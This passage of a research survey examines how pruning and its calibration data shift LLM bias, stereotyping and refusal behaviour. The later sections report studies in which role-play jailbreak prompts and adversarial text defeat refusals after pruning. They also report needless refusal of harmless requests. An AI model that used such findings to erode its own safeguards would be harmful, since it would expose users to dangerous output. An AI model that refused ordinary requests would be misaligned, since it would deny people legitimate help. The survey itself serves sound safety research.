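With HGLA, the opinions in the calibration text did affect the summaries. All three unpruned models leaned left. The raw SPD values give these shares of left-leaning sentences, where 50% would be balanced:

| Model | Unpruned | Left-only text, 30% sparsity | Right-only text, 30% sparsity | Left-only text, 40% sparsity | Right-only text, 40% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
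| Llama 3 8B | 59% | 57% | 53% | 55% | 51% |
| Gemma 2B | 64% | 74% | 66% | 71% | 58% |
| TinyLlama | 54% | 53% | 40% | 52% | 33% |

In all six comparisons, calibrating on right-leaning tweets gave a summary 4 to 20 points further to the right than calibrating on left-leaning ones. At 10% and 20% sparsity, this happened in only three of six comparisons. Wanda's raw values show no consistent direction at any of these sparsities.

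TinyLlama shows the risk of this approach. It started close to balance, but right-only calibration at 40% sparsity left two thirds of its sentences leaning right. Its BUR and UER scores, which don't use the stance classifier, improved by 0.067 and 0.011. The measures therefore conflict on whether HGLA made these summaries fairer or merely biased them the other way.

The next table compares HGLA with Wanda, using the reported reductions in lean. Positive numbers mean that the summaries became more balanced than those of the unpruned model:

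| Model and calibration text | Wanda, 30% | HGLA, 30% | Wanda, 40% | HGLA, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, right-only | +0.082 | +0.119 | −0.128 | +0.170 |
| Llama 3 8B, left-only | ±0.183 | +0.043 | −0.156 | +0.092 |
| Gemma 2B, right-only | +0.225 | −0.052 | +0.038 | +0.112 |
| Gemma 2B, left-only | +0.095 | −0.205 | −0.030 | −0.153 |
| TinyLlama, right-only | +0.006 | −0.111 | +0.006 | −0.258 |
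| TinyLlama, left-only | −0.015 | +0.037 | −0.082 | +0.040 |

One Wanda result has a minus sign in the paper's main text and a plus sign in its appendix.

HGLA did best on Llama 3 8B at 40% sparsity with right-only text, where it removed almost all of the lean. In the same setting, Wanda increased the lean to either 63% or 66% left-leaning sentences, depending on which of its two published values is right. HGLA's summaries also shared slightly more words with human-written ones than Wanda's did, scoring 0.212 compared with 0.188 on ROUGE-1, which measures this overlap.

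The method is much less reliable across the other settings. Counting all four sparsities, HGLA reduced the political lean in 11 of 24 one-sided settings. With left-only text, it made Gemma 2B less balanced at every sparsity and did worse than Wanda each time. Huang and colleagues found that HGLA's political SPD differed significantly from Wanda's in seven of the 24 settings, and HGLA had the better score in only two of those.

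Some of the smaller differences are probably noise. Assuming that each summary has five sentences and that each sentence is equally likely to lean either way, the difference between two equally fair models would have a standard deviation of about 0.06 on this scale. Changes of less than about 0.12 would then be weak evidence on their own. A test of 100 summaries is small for effects like these.

The unpruned models' review summaries leaned positive. About 69% of TinyLlama's sentences were positive, as were 75% of Llama 3 8B's and 89% of Gemma 2B's. HGLA's largest gain from one-sided calibration data was for Gemma 2B at 40% sparsity, calibrated on negative reviews only, where it reduced the lean by 0.219 and Wanda reduced it by 0.027. But HGLA's summaries also lost much of their quality, with a ROUGE-1 score of only 0.117, down from 0.271 at 10% sparsity. For Llama 3 8B in the same setting,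 HGLA increased the lean by 0.112 and Wanda increased it by 0.050.

### The human evaluation

Huang and colleagues also asked people which of two summaries better preserved the balance of the original reviews. They used one setting, TinyLlama at 30% sparsity with negative-only calibration, because it had shown improved fairness. Three annotators judged each of 100 random pairs, and the majority decided the winner. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.555, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper calls this substantial, but it is moderate on a common scale.

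They converted the judgements into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a win against a higher-rated opponent earns more points. Every method started at 1,400:

| Method | Elo rating | HGLA's expected share of wins against it |
|---|---|---|
| HGLA | 1450.6 | – |
| SparseGPT | 1420.3 | 54% |
| Wanda | 1404.2 | 57% |
| GBLM-Pruner | 1374.9 | 61% |
| GBLM-Pruner, gradients only | 1350.0 | 64% |

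HGLA's lead over SparseGPT is too small to show that people would prefer it in general. With five methods and 100 pairs, each method was in about 40 comparisons, and HGLA was compared directly with SparseGPT only about ten times. Because a comparison between equally rated methods moves each rating by eight points, random choices by the annotators would typically have left a rating about 35 points or more from where it started. The gap between HGLA and the gradient-only method is better evidence of a real difference.

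The annotators' ranking also differs from the SPD ranking. In this setting, GBLM-Pruner had the largest improvement in SPD (0.150) and SparseGPT the smallest (0.018), but the annotators put SparseGPT second and GBLM-Pruner fourth. BUR matched the annotators' order much better, with only Wanda and SparseGPT swapped. This is only one setting, but it suggests that SPD may be a poor main measure for reviews.

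### Other evidence on political behaviour

No one appears to have published a replication of this experiment, and there is very little other work on political behaviour after pruning. *Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) includes political ideologies as one category in a broader test of bias. The test uses a classifier to measure how often a model writes negatively about a group, not the model's own leaning or its fairness as a summariser. Every method that needed calibration data used the same 128 C4 sequences, so the results cannot show whether other text would have changed the score.

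Researchers could also give a pruned model a political questionnaire, but the result would depend partly on the wording of the prompt. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) studied a questionnaire that places people on economic and social scales. It found that prompt phrasing and fine-tuning affected models' scores, while standard text-generation settings had little influence. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that reminding a model that it was taking a political test moved most results slightly towards the centre. Researchers comparing a model before and after pruning would therefore need to use the same prompts both times.

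Model size is not a good guide to how pruning will affect political bias. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, compared models' answers with the positions of German parties and found a stronger left-leaning bias in larger models. Those models were trained separately and differ in more than size, so the result does not show that pruning a model would weaken its bias. In the pruning experiment, the unpruned Gemma 2B leaned further left than Llama 3 8B, which is four times as large.

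Another gap in the evidence is that the pruning experiment tested only evenly divided collections, while real political discussions are often uneven. In their 2024 paper, Huang, Fayek and Zhang had nine small unpruned models summarise collections in which 75% of the tweets leaned right. The average SPD ranged from −0.20 to −0.35, so 45% to 60% of the summary sentences leaned left, although only 25% of the tweets did.

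## Stereotypes and differences between demographic groups

A model can balance opinions fairly in its summaries and still treat people differently because of their age, sex, race or religion. Pruning might cause or widen such differences regardless of the calibration text. The choice of text might also change their size, and someone might choose it to reduce them. Most of the evidence concerns only the effect of pruning itself.

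### Image classifiers

Researchers first described the problem in image classifiers. Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, removed a network's smallest weights while training it to sort photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. At 50% sparsity, overall accuracy fell only from 76.68% to 75.87%, but the change in accuracy for 170 classes differed significantly from the overall change. At 90% sparsity, overall accuracy was 72.60% and 637 classes differed significantly, compared with about 50 expected by chance. The losses were concentrated in a small group of classes. The images whose predicted label changed were hard to classify even before pruning, and human judges found the official label wrong or inadequate for 20% of them, compared with 9% of other images.

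In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained a network to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training images, and blond women 14%. Removing 95% of the weights made the network 50% more likely to mislabel a man as blond, but only 6% more likely to make this mistake with a woman.

These are relative increases from low rates. The actual rate rose from 0.93% to about 1.39% for men and from 4.12% to about 4.38% for women. The overall error rate rose by about 25% for both sexes, so the conclusion that pruning hurts small groups most depends on which errors are counted. The difference by age is clearer. The error rate rose by 36% for people not labelled as young and by 21% for those who were.

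### Speech recognition

Both of those experiments used magnitude pruning, which needs no calibration set. Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, also used no calibration set when they pruned Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, inside a system that passes its output to a language model. They removed layers two at a time from the top of the part of Whisper that processes sound, in a fixed order, so data did not influence which layers they removed. After each cut, they retrained the small network that connects Whisper to the language model.

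They tested the system on Fair-Speech, a set of 26,417 recordings whose speakers reported their ethnicity. These are some of the word error rates for the largest Whisper model, which has 32 such layers:

| Speakers | No layers removed | Two removed | Eight removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 13.7% | 13.1% | 26.5% |
| White | 20.6% | 20.1% | 31.7% |
| Black | 27.2% | 28.1% | 51.0% |
| All groups | 21.6% | 21.1% | 37.6% |

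Removing two layers slightly lowered the overall error rate but raised it by 0.9 points for Black speakers. That rise is weak evidence, because Kolluri and colleagues tested seven groups and trained each version only once. Removing eight layers had a much larger effect, widening the gap between Black and Asian speakers from 13.5 to 24.5 points. The ratio between their error rates barely changed, from 1.99 to 1.92, because the rate for Asian speakers also nearly doubled. Between Black and white speakers, both the gap and the ratio grew, with the ratio rising from 1.32 to 1.61.

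Demographic gaps can grow even when pruning uses no calibration set. The retraining data could still have contributed, since it came from Common Voice, whose volunteer recordings may not represent all groups equally well.

Pruning doesn't always widen the relative gap between groups. On Common Voice's own English test, speakers with Indian and other South Asian accents had 1.42 times the error rate of American speakers before pruning and 1.39 times afterwards. Kolluri and colleagues also cite *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) as finding that moderate pruning need not increase bias, but that gaps for particular groups appear at high sparsity.

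### Stereotypes in question answering

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, is a common test of stereotyping in language models. Its ambiguous questions describe two people from different groups and ask something that the text doesn't answer. For example, a passage might say that a 70-year-old and a 25-year-old applied for the same job, and then ask which of them is bad with computers. The model can choose either person or say that the answer is unknown. "Unknown" is correct, and choosing the older applicant would follow a stereotype.

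Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, gave 12,148 such questions to three chat models. They tested each model before pruning and after random, magnitude and Wanda pruning at four sparsities, which makes 39 configurations, and asked every question five times. These are the results for Wanda:

| Model | Stereotyped answers, dense | At 50% sparsity | At 70% sparsity | Perplexity, dense | At 50% sparsity | At 70% sparsity |
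|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% | 8.94 | 13.10 | 67.71 |
| Mistral 7B | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% | 4.37 | 4.52 | 7.12 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% | 4.44 | 5.66 | 19.40 |

Rath and Maliakkal describe a "Smart Pruning Paradox", in which Wanda preserves perplexity best but increases bias most. Their main example is Mistral at 50% sparsity, where perplexity rose by only 3.5% but stereotyped answers rose by 84%. The other two models, Gemma and Phi, do not show this at 50% sparsity. Both gave about as many stereotyped answers after Wanda as before pruning, and Phi gave far more after magnitude pruning, which pushed it to the level of random guessing.

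At 70% sparsity, the main change was that the models answered "unknown" much less often. Gemma chose it for 92.9% of questions before pruning and 33.7% afterwards, about what random guessing among three answers would give. When the models did pick a person, the share of answers that followed the stereotype fell from about 92% to 50% for Gemma, from 71% to 55% for Mistral, and from 74% to 52% for Phi, so the pruned models' choice between the two people was close to random. Because they named someone much more often, a user would still see more stereotyped answers, along with many more that go against the stereotype.

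Rath and Maliakkal report that 48% to 59% of previously unbiased questions became biased at 70% sparsity. They counted a question as biased if the pruned model gave the stereotyped answer in any of five attempts. A model that guessed independently each time would do so for 87% of questions, and one that always repeated its first guess would do so for 33%. The reported shares fall between these values, so guessing could explain them.

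Mistral's results at 50% sparsity are better evidence of real stereotyping. If the model had simply stopped answering "unknown" and picked a person at random instead, half its answers would have been stereotyped. The share was 61.7% on questions about age and 58.5% on questions about wealth and social class, but between 43% and 50% on gender, race and religion, where random choice remains a possible explanation.

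Rath and Maliakkal suggest that Wanda keeps the weights that produce fluent text and removes others that help a model withhold judgement. If so, different calibration text might protect the weights that are now removed. Their experiment cannot test this because they always calibrated Wanda with 128 sequences from C4, which they list as a limitation.

### How the calibration set affects bias scores

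*Debias-SparseGPT* (Proskurina, Metzler and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. It mainly presents a new pruning method, but it also compares two calibration sets for pruning Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary SparseGPT in the 2:4 pattern. One contained only short sentence pairs from StereoSet, a collection written to test language models for stereotypes about gender, race, religion and other traits. The other also included 256 conversations from UltraChat, a broad set of chat dialogues.

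The three bias tests were BBQ, UnQover and CrowS-Pairs. UnQover resembles BBQ, and the score on both is the share of questions that the model correctly identifies as unanswerable from the text. CrowS-Pairs compares two nearly identical sentences, one of which expresses a stereotype. Its score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, and the ideal score is 50%.

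| Calibration text | UnQover | BBQ | CrowS-Pairs | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense model) | 73.2% | 86.3% | 60.8% | 68.7% |
| StereoSet pairs | 28.5% | 64.1% | 57.6% | 50.4% |
| StereoSet pairs and UltraChat | 42.5% | 75.2% | 59.2% | 53.8% |

Adding ordinary conversations, which were not chosen for their relevance to bias, to the StereoSet calibration pairs raised the UnQover score by 14 points and the BBQ score by 11. The most likely reason is that the StereoSet pairs are poor calibration text, with only about 4,000 distinct tokens, and that the added conversations preserved more of the model's general ability to read and answer questions. CrowS-Pairs doesn't require this ability, and its score moved slightly away from the ideal.

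Nobody has yet shown how much the usual calibration datasets, such as C4 or Wikipedia, differ in their effect on stereotypes. Huang and colleagues did not compare such datasets in their experiment on summaries.

Searches found no pruning study that varies the dialect of the calibration text, or the demographic groups that wrote it or appear in it. Such a study would be useful because even unpruned models treat dialects differently. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) compared the sentiment that six models assigned to posts in African American English and to the same posts in Standard American English. After excluding posts whose label changed merely because of translation, it found that the label changed with the dialect for 13% to 48% of posts, depending on the model. C4's language filter may have removed much of the writing in dialect. If pruning harms a model's handling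 of African American English as it harms its handling of Swahili, adding text in that dialect to the calibration set might help, but this is untested.

### How Debias-SparseGPT works

Debias-SparseGPT is designed to keep pruning from increasing a model's bias. Its calibration data are 4,212 paired examples from StereoSet. According to Proskurina and colleagues, the two sentences in a pair have the same number of tokens and differ only in the group they name, as in a claim that women can't drive and the same claim about men.

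At each layer, the method records the activations for the first sentence, X₀, and for the second, X₁, and subtracts them token by token to get ΔX = X₀ − X₁. A language model reads from left to right, so the activations are identical until the group is named. The difference comes entirely from that word and the ones after it. The method then replaces SparseGPT's matrix H with

H = X₀X₀ᵀ + X₁X₁ᵀ + 2ΔXΔXᵀ.

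The first two terms are what SparseGPT would compute from the same sentences. The third gives extra importance to inputs that change when the group changes. The method then uses SparseGPT's formulas unchanged, so the new H affects both which weights it removes and how it adjusts the rest.

For example, suppose two weights of equal size act on inputs A and B. Input A has an activation of 2 on both sentences, while B has 2 on the first and 0 on the second. If we ignore correlations between inputs, the estimated error from removing each weight depends on its input's diagonal entry in H. Under SparseGPT, this entry is 2² + 2² = 8 for A and 2² + 0² = 4 for B, so SparseGPT removes the weight on B. The third term adds nothing for A but adds 2 × 2² = 8 for B, raising B's entry to 12. Debias-SparseGPT therefore removes the weight on A.

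The debiasing method keeps the weight that distinguishes the two groups because it aims to preserve the difference between a layer's two outputs. Its formula has no term that would make the outputs more alike, so nothing in it would make a biased model fairer than it was before pruning.

### Results against SparseGPT and Wanda

Proskurina and colleagues tested nine models with a 1:4 pattern, which removes one weight in every four. They calibrated Wanda and SparseGPT on the same sentence pairs. Averaging their results over the nine models gives:

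| Method | UnQover | BBQ | CrowS-Pairs | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (dense model) | 44.2% | 70.4% | 62.6% | 57.7% |
| Wanda | 41.0% | 64.0% | 62.4% | 53.8% |
| SparseGPT | 41.9% | 64.9% | 61.9% | 54.4% |
| Debias-SparseGPT | 46.9% | 65.3% | 61.5% | 54.9% |

Pruning with Wanda or SparseGPT lowered the BBQ score by about six points but hardly changed the CrowS-Pairs score. Like the results at 70% sparsity above, this suggests that pruning weakens a model's ability to recognise missing information more than it strengthens its preference for stereotypes.

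Debias-SparseGPT kept as much general ability as SparseGPT and beat it on UnQover for all nine models. More than half of the average gain comes from Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 60.5%, compared with 35.6% under SparseGPT. The dense model scored only 30.1%, so the method went far beyond preserving its behaviour, and the formula doesn't explain this result. Proskurina and colleagues point out that the dense Llama had low confidence in its answers. Its confidence averaged 55% even when it was right, compared with 96% for Qwen2.5-7B, so small changes could change many of its answers.

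The large gain also depended on the pruning pattern. With the same share of Llama's weights removed but no required pattern, Debias-SparseGPT scored 34.9% and SparseGPT 27.3%. At 50% unstructured sparsity, they scored 28.6% and 27.4%, both below the 33% expected from guessing.

For Qwen2.5-7B in the 2:4 pattern, the calibration text mattered more than the new term. With only the sentence pairs, Debias-SparseGPT scored 3.5 points lower than SparseGPT on UnQover. With UltraChat added, it scored 4.8 points higher, at 47.3%. Adding the same conversations improved ordinary SparseGPT by 14 points.

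### Does the benefit transfer?

None of the three bias tests supplied the calibration pairs, so the gain on UnQover is evidence of transfer to another benchmark. The evidence from the other two tests is much weaker. In Proskurina and colleagues' 1:4 results, BBQ scores rose for five models and fell for four, with an average gain of 0.4 points, although they describe a consistent improvement across all models. CrowS-Pairs most resembles the calibration pairs, because it also compares sentences that differ in the group they mention, but its average score moved only 0.4 points closer to the ideal.

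They also calibrated on pairs about one trait at a time, always with UltraChat added and always with Qwen2.5-7B in the 2:4 pattern. These are the UnQover scores for different kinds of question:

| Calibration pairs | Religion | Nationality | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, gender | 34.5% | 22.3% | 32.5% | 55.5% |
| StereoSet, race | 45.3% | 25.7% | 38.6% | 55.2% |
| StereoSet, religion | 57.7% | 40.7% | 53.0% | 58.5% |
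| StereoSet, all | 44.1% | 40.0% | 45.6% | 59.4% |
| CrowS-Pairs, all | 41.2% | 27.9% | 37.9% | 52.2% |

Pairs about religion gave better results on race than pairs about race did, and better results on gender than pairs about gender did. The pairs therefore do not need to match the trait being tested to be effective. Similarly, the best calibration set for a general-knowledge benchmark is often not the benchmark's own data. The number of conversations also had a large effect, with UnQover scores of 32.6% for four, 50.3% for 64 and 48.0% for 1,024. Some of the differences between traits may therefore come from the amount or variety of text. Repeated runs with different samples would show how much of the variation is due to chance.

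The experiments also lack a more basic comparison, between StereoSet pairs and general calibration data. Every method used the pairs, which makes the comparison between methods fair but tells us little about normal practice. SparseGPT might do as well on UnQover and BBQ when calibrated on C4, or on the equal mixture of subjects that Xu and colleagues tested.

### Removing the neurons that respond to a group

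Martra, Martínez Cámara and Ureña López (2026), in *Fairness Pruning*, also use pairs of prompts that differ in one trait, but they remove the parts of the model that respond to the difference instead of protecting them. They wrote 70 pairs in English and 100 in Spanish. In one pair, one prompt describes a man approaching an officer on the street and the other describes a woman doing the same, and the model has to continue the story.

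For each neuron in the feed-forward layers, they average the activation over all tokens of each prompt and take the absolute difference between the two versions:

BiasScore = average over pairs of |mean activation on version 1 − mean activation on version 2|

If a neuron's mean activation is 0.5 for one version and 0.2 for the other, that pair adds 0.3 to the neuron's score. The researchers then set the highest-scoring neurons to zero, between one and 40 per experiment. They did this to find out what these neurons do rather than to compress the model, since removing at most 40 of the 131,072 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B saves practically nothing.

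Removing them changed the bias scores in both directions. On ambiguous questions, BBQ's bias score is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of opposite ones, so zero is ideal. EsBBQ is a Spanish version adapted to Spanish society. These are the scores on questions about religion:

| Model and test | Dense | Neurons removed | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, English | 5.33% | 5 for religion | 3.67% |
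| Llama-3.2-1B, English | 5.33% | 40 for religion | 6.67% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, English | 6.00% | 5 for religion | 6.67% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, English | 6.00% | 20 for religion | 1.50% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Spanish | −3.24% | 5 for religion | −5.56% |
| Salamandra-2B, Spanish | −9.72% | 5 for age | −14.81% |
| Salamandra-2B, Spanish | −9.72% | 20 for age | −7.87% |

In Spanish, Llama-3.2-1B and Salamandra both leaned against the stereotype before any neurons were removed, and removing five religion neurons from Llama-3.2-1B made it lean further in that direction. Removing neurons chosen for age also changed Salamandra's answers about religion.

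Martra and colleagues attribute the mixed results to the absolute value in the BiasScore. A neuron that pushes the model towards a stereotype can have the same score as one that holds it back, so removing the few highest-scoring neurons may reduce bias or increase it. They propose using pairs where the version that triggers the biased response is known beforehand, so that the score could keep its sign.

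Noise could also explain the smaller changes. With 600 ambiguous English questions about religion, the score would fall from 5.33% to 3.67% if just five answers switched from the stereotype to its opposite. The best result, for the 3B model, would take about 14 switches. The Spanish scores are all multiples of 1/216, which suggests that the Spanish test was even smaller. The experiments also lack a comparison with randomly chosen neurons, which would show whether the high-scoring neurons are special.

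In four experiments with Llama-3.2-1B, general ability hardly changed, with retention on five tests averaging 99.49%. Martra and colleagues think this confirms that separate circuits handle demographic traits and general ability, but removing any five or 20 neurons might have had just as little effect.

The language of the prompts changed which neurons scored highest. In the two Llama models, the top 1% of neurons for English and Spanish prompts had Jaccard similarities of 0.13 to 0.20. The two sets shared roughly a quarter to a third of their neurons, far more than chance would produce, but prompts in one language would still miss most of the top neurons for the other.

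### Racial bias in different situations

Even within one language, bias in one situation may involve different neurons from bias in another. In *Breaking Down Bias*, Ma, Salinas and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct how much to offer for items such as a car or a piano. They changed only the seller's name, using names that Americans strongly associate with Black or white people. The prices the model suggested were lower for sellers with Black-associated names, by an average of 0.59 standard deviations across ten products that the researchers had selected from 30 for their large gaps.

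To find the neurons responsible, they ran both sets of prompts through the model and scored each neuron with a variant of Wanda's score. They removed neurons that ranked in the top 40% for Black-associated names but outside the top 35% for white-associated ones. The prompts thus served as two small calibration sets, and a neuron's removal depended on how they differed. The result depended on which prompts they used to choose the neurons:

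| Prompts used to choose the neurons | Remaining price gap |
|---|---|
| None (dense model) | −0.59 |
| The same product | +0.07 |
| The nine other products | −0.20 |
| Services, leisure activities and finance | −0.37 |

Choosing neurons with the same prompt removed the gap almost completely, but choosing them with prompts from other situations removed only 37% of it. The paper's abstract describes this as poor transfer from financial decisions to commercial transactions. The financial prompts asked how much income to save for expenses such as school fees. However, the experiment doesn't isolate finance, because the neurons in the last row also had to stand out for services and leisure activities.

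Ma and colleagues conclude that the model represents racial bias only partly as a general concept, and that much of it is specific to the situation. But they removed the fewest neurons for the last row, because they selected only those that appeared in all nine sets of results from the three other situations. Removing fewer neurons would probably reduce the gap less, even if all of them were relevant. Removing equal numbers in each case would separate the two explanations.

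The experiments also measured little besides bias. At least 98% of the pruned models' answers stayed within the dense model's range of prices, but this doesn't show whether the models could still do other work. The safest reading is that someone who deploys a model to advise on prices should take the prompts used to find bias from that task, then test the pruned model on different products.

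## Refusal of harmful requests and truthfulness

Developers train a chat model on a huge amount of ordinary text and then, near the end of training, on conversations in which a user asks for something dangerous and the assistant refuses. Web pages rarely resemble these conversations, so a random draw of 128 C4 sequences probably won't contain a harmful request followed by a refusal. Inputs that become large mainly when a model processes a harmful request will therefore have small norms on C4, and Wanda will tend to remove the weights applied to them. The equal mixture that protected mathematics and code in Xu and colleagues' experiments also contained no refusals.

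Safety behaviour depends on a small share of a model's weights, as Li, Yi and colleagues note in *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (2025). *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) argues that pruning methods treat these weights as redundant because refusal makes up only a small part of a model's training.

Pruning without calibration text also weakens refusal, so the text cannot be the whole explanation. *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (2026) reports that removing the smallest 10% or 20% of weights severely destabilised safety behaviour, by an amount that varied between models.

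### Light pruning

Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024) found the opposite effect in an early experiment, reported in *Pruning for Protection*. They wrote 225 harmful requests and put each into ten prompts designed to talk a model out of refusing, for example by asking it to play a character. They gave all 2,250 prompts to three 7-billion-weight chat models, before and after using Wanda to remove 10%, 20% or 30% of the attention layers' weights.

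LLaMA-2 Chat refused most often before pruning and also improved most, with its refusal rates rising by an average of 8.5%. But at 30% sparsity, it refused less often than the unpruned model. Vicuna 1.3 improved up to 20% sparsity, and Mistral Instruct hardly changed.

This pruning was very light. Attention layers hold about a third of LLaMA-2 7B's weights, so removing 20% of the attention weights removes less than 7% of the model.

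Hasan and colleagues counted useless or incorrect answers as failures to refuse, so garbled output cannot explain the improvement. They suggest that pruning made the models less distracted by the artificial wording around each request. The pruned models could also have become worse at following role-play instructions, or quicker to refuse anything unusual. Testing harmless requests in the same ten prompts would have helped distinguish these explanations.

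### Losses at higher sparsity

Later experiments removed more of the model, and refusal weakened in most of them. Li and colleagues used Wanda at 50% sparsity to prune two text-only chat models and six models that also read images. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026), Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues removed whole layers from four small chat models.

| Study | Models | Removed | Calibration text | Result |
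|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | Three 7B chat models | 10–30% of attention weights | Not varied | Refusal rose in two models up to 20% sparsity |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 50% of weights | Alpaca, without safety-related requests | Unsafe answers rose from 0% to 6% |
| Li and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 50% of weights | Alpaca, without safety-related requests | Unsafe answers rose from 4% to 23% |
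| Li and colleagues | Six vision-language models | 50% of weights | Harmless images and instructions | Unsafe answers rose by 2.7 to 15.5 points |
| Dhoka and colleagues | Four models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights | 12.5–25% of layers | Mixture that included refusals | Refusal of unsafe prompts fell from 66–97% to 29–51% |

The difference in sparsity is enough to explain most of the disagreement between these results, since Hasan and colleagues also saw refusal decline once they removed more weights. The studies differ in their models, requests and ways of judging answers too, so the table cannot show how much of the loss came from the calibration text.

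Including refusals in the calibration set did not prevent the loss in the last row. Dhoka and colleagues chose layers using 126 examples, 21 of them from a collection that mixed harmful and harmless requests. However, they scored layers the same way as ShortGPT, which picked almost the same layers whatever text it used. Calibration text might protect refusal better when a method removes individual weights.

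### Calibrating on refusals

In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) tested how calibration data affects refusal. They pruned two chat models to 50% sparsity with Wanda and changed only the calibration set. One set contained harmful instructions from the AdvBench collection, together with Llama-2's refusals. The other was Alpaca with safety-related requests removed. They then tested the models on 100 AdvBench instructions kept out of the calibration set, and counted an answer as compliance if it contained none of the usual refusal phrases.

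| Model and calibration text | Compliance, plain requests | Compliance, requests with adversarial text added | Mean accuracy on five general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, dense | 16% | 9% | – |
| Wanda, Alpaca | 17% | 24% | 61.2% |
| Wanda, refusals | 17% | 13% | 59.5% |
| Magnitude pruning | 60% | 35% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3 8B, dense | 1% | 1% | – |
| Wanda, Alpaca | 4% | 13% | 61.7% |
| Wanda, refusals | 1% | 4% | 61.4% |

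Calibrating on refusals made no difference on plain requests for Llama-2 and changed three answers out of 100 for Llama-3. It helped more when the requests included text designed to defeat refusal, lowering compliance by 11 points in Llama-2 and 9 in Llama-3. These drops are about twice what chance would typically produce with 100 requests. Calibrating on refusals also lowered general accuracy by 1.7 points for Llama-2 and 0.3 for Llama-3.

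Llama-2 complied with far fewer plain harmful requests after pruning with Alpaca as calibration data than after magnitude pruning, even though Alpaca contained no refusals. Ordinary instructions and answers may therefore protect much of what a model needs in order to refuse, such as the ability to recognise a request and reply to it. Chhabra and Khalili did not test C4, which has less of this kind of text.

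The size of the loss with Alpaca is uncertain. Li and colleagues found the jump from 4% to 23% in Llama 3.1 8B using the same 100 requests, also after Wanda pruning to 50% with Alpaca. But their model was slightly newer, they used a classifier, Llama Guard, to judge whether each answer was unsafe, and they computed Wanda's norms from the answers without the instructions. Any of these differences could explain why their result was so much worse than the 4% for Llama-3 8B.

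Chhabra and Khalili also looked for the cause inside the models. They defined a model's refusal direction as the difference between a layer's average activations on harmful instructions and its average activations on harmless ones. Strengthening the activations along this direction made the models refuse harmless requests. After quantization, the direction's cosine similarity to the original was at least 0.99, where 1 means the same direction. After pruning, the similarity ranged from 0.34 to 0.90.

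They conclude that this shift explains why pruning harms safety more than quantization does, but their comparison of calibration sets doesn't fit that explanation. Calibrating on refusals moved the direction further than calibrating on Alpaca did, yet the resulting models complied with harmful requests less often. In Llama-2, the similarity between the directions before and after pruning was 0.35 with refusals and 0.54 with Alpaca, and in Llama-3 it was 0.73 and 0.90. Some of the directions also came from different layers before and after pruning, which makes their similarity harder to interpret.

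Their remedy slightly amplifies the part of one layer's output that lies along the original refusal direction. In Llama-2 calibrated on Alpaca, it lowered compliance with the adversarial requests from 24% to about 14%, a relative reduction of 41%, and barely changed general accuracy. The update fills in some of the zeros that pruning created, so that layer loses some of its sparsity.

### Needless refusal

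Tests of refusal need harmless requests as well as harmful ones, preferably harmless ones that look dangerous, because a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests alone. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), which prunes weights linked to harmful output, includes a comparison method that produced no unsafe answers but also refused every harmless request. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) built a test for models that read images, pairing harmful inputs with similar harmless ones. They report that pruning sharply reduced genuine refusals.

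Dhoka and colleagues measured how often models refused 100 unsafe and 100 harmless prompts from XSTest. The unpruned Qwen2.5-1.5B refused 97% of the unsafe prompts but also 51% of the harmless ones. The researchers then removed a quarter of its layers and briefly trained the pruned model on the unpruned model's answers. When the training data included refusals, the pruned model still refused 52% to 59% of harmless prompts. Without refusals in the training data, it refused only 6% of harmless prompts, but it also refused only 50% of unsafe ones.

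A combined score can hide this kind of change. The average of the share of unsafe prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts answered is 73% for the original Qwen model and 72% for the version trained without refusals, although the two behave very differently. In *UniComp*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) also combine exaggerated caution, refusal of misuse and resistance to adversarial prompts into a single safety score. They conclude that a pruned model's performance on ordinary tasks does not reliably indicate its safety.

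No published study appears to have changed only the calibration set for pruning and measured refusal of both harmful and harmless requests. Chhabra and Khalili tested only harmful requests, so they could not tell whether calibrating on refusals had made their models more cautious in general. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) found that 4-bit quantization raised needless refusal by 22.4 points in one model and lowered it by 15.2 in another, so compression may not always change it in the same direction.

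### Restoring weights after pruning

Hierarchical Safety Realignment (HSR), the method that Li and colleagues propose, uses two calibration sets. The safety set contains harmful instructions with refusals, and the utility set contains harmless instructions with ordinary answers. HSR prunes the model using the utility set and then restores a few of the removed weights in two steps:

1. It almost switches off each attention head in turn (a head is one of several parallel parts of an attention layer) and measures how much the model's activations on harmful instructions change. It selects the few heads that cause the largest change.
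2. Within those heads, it scores every weight on both sets, using Wanda, SparseGPT or a gradient-based score. It restores removed weights that rank high on the safety set and only just missed the cutoff on the utility set.

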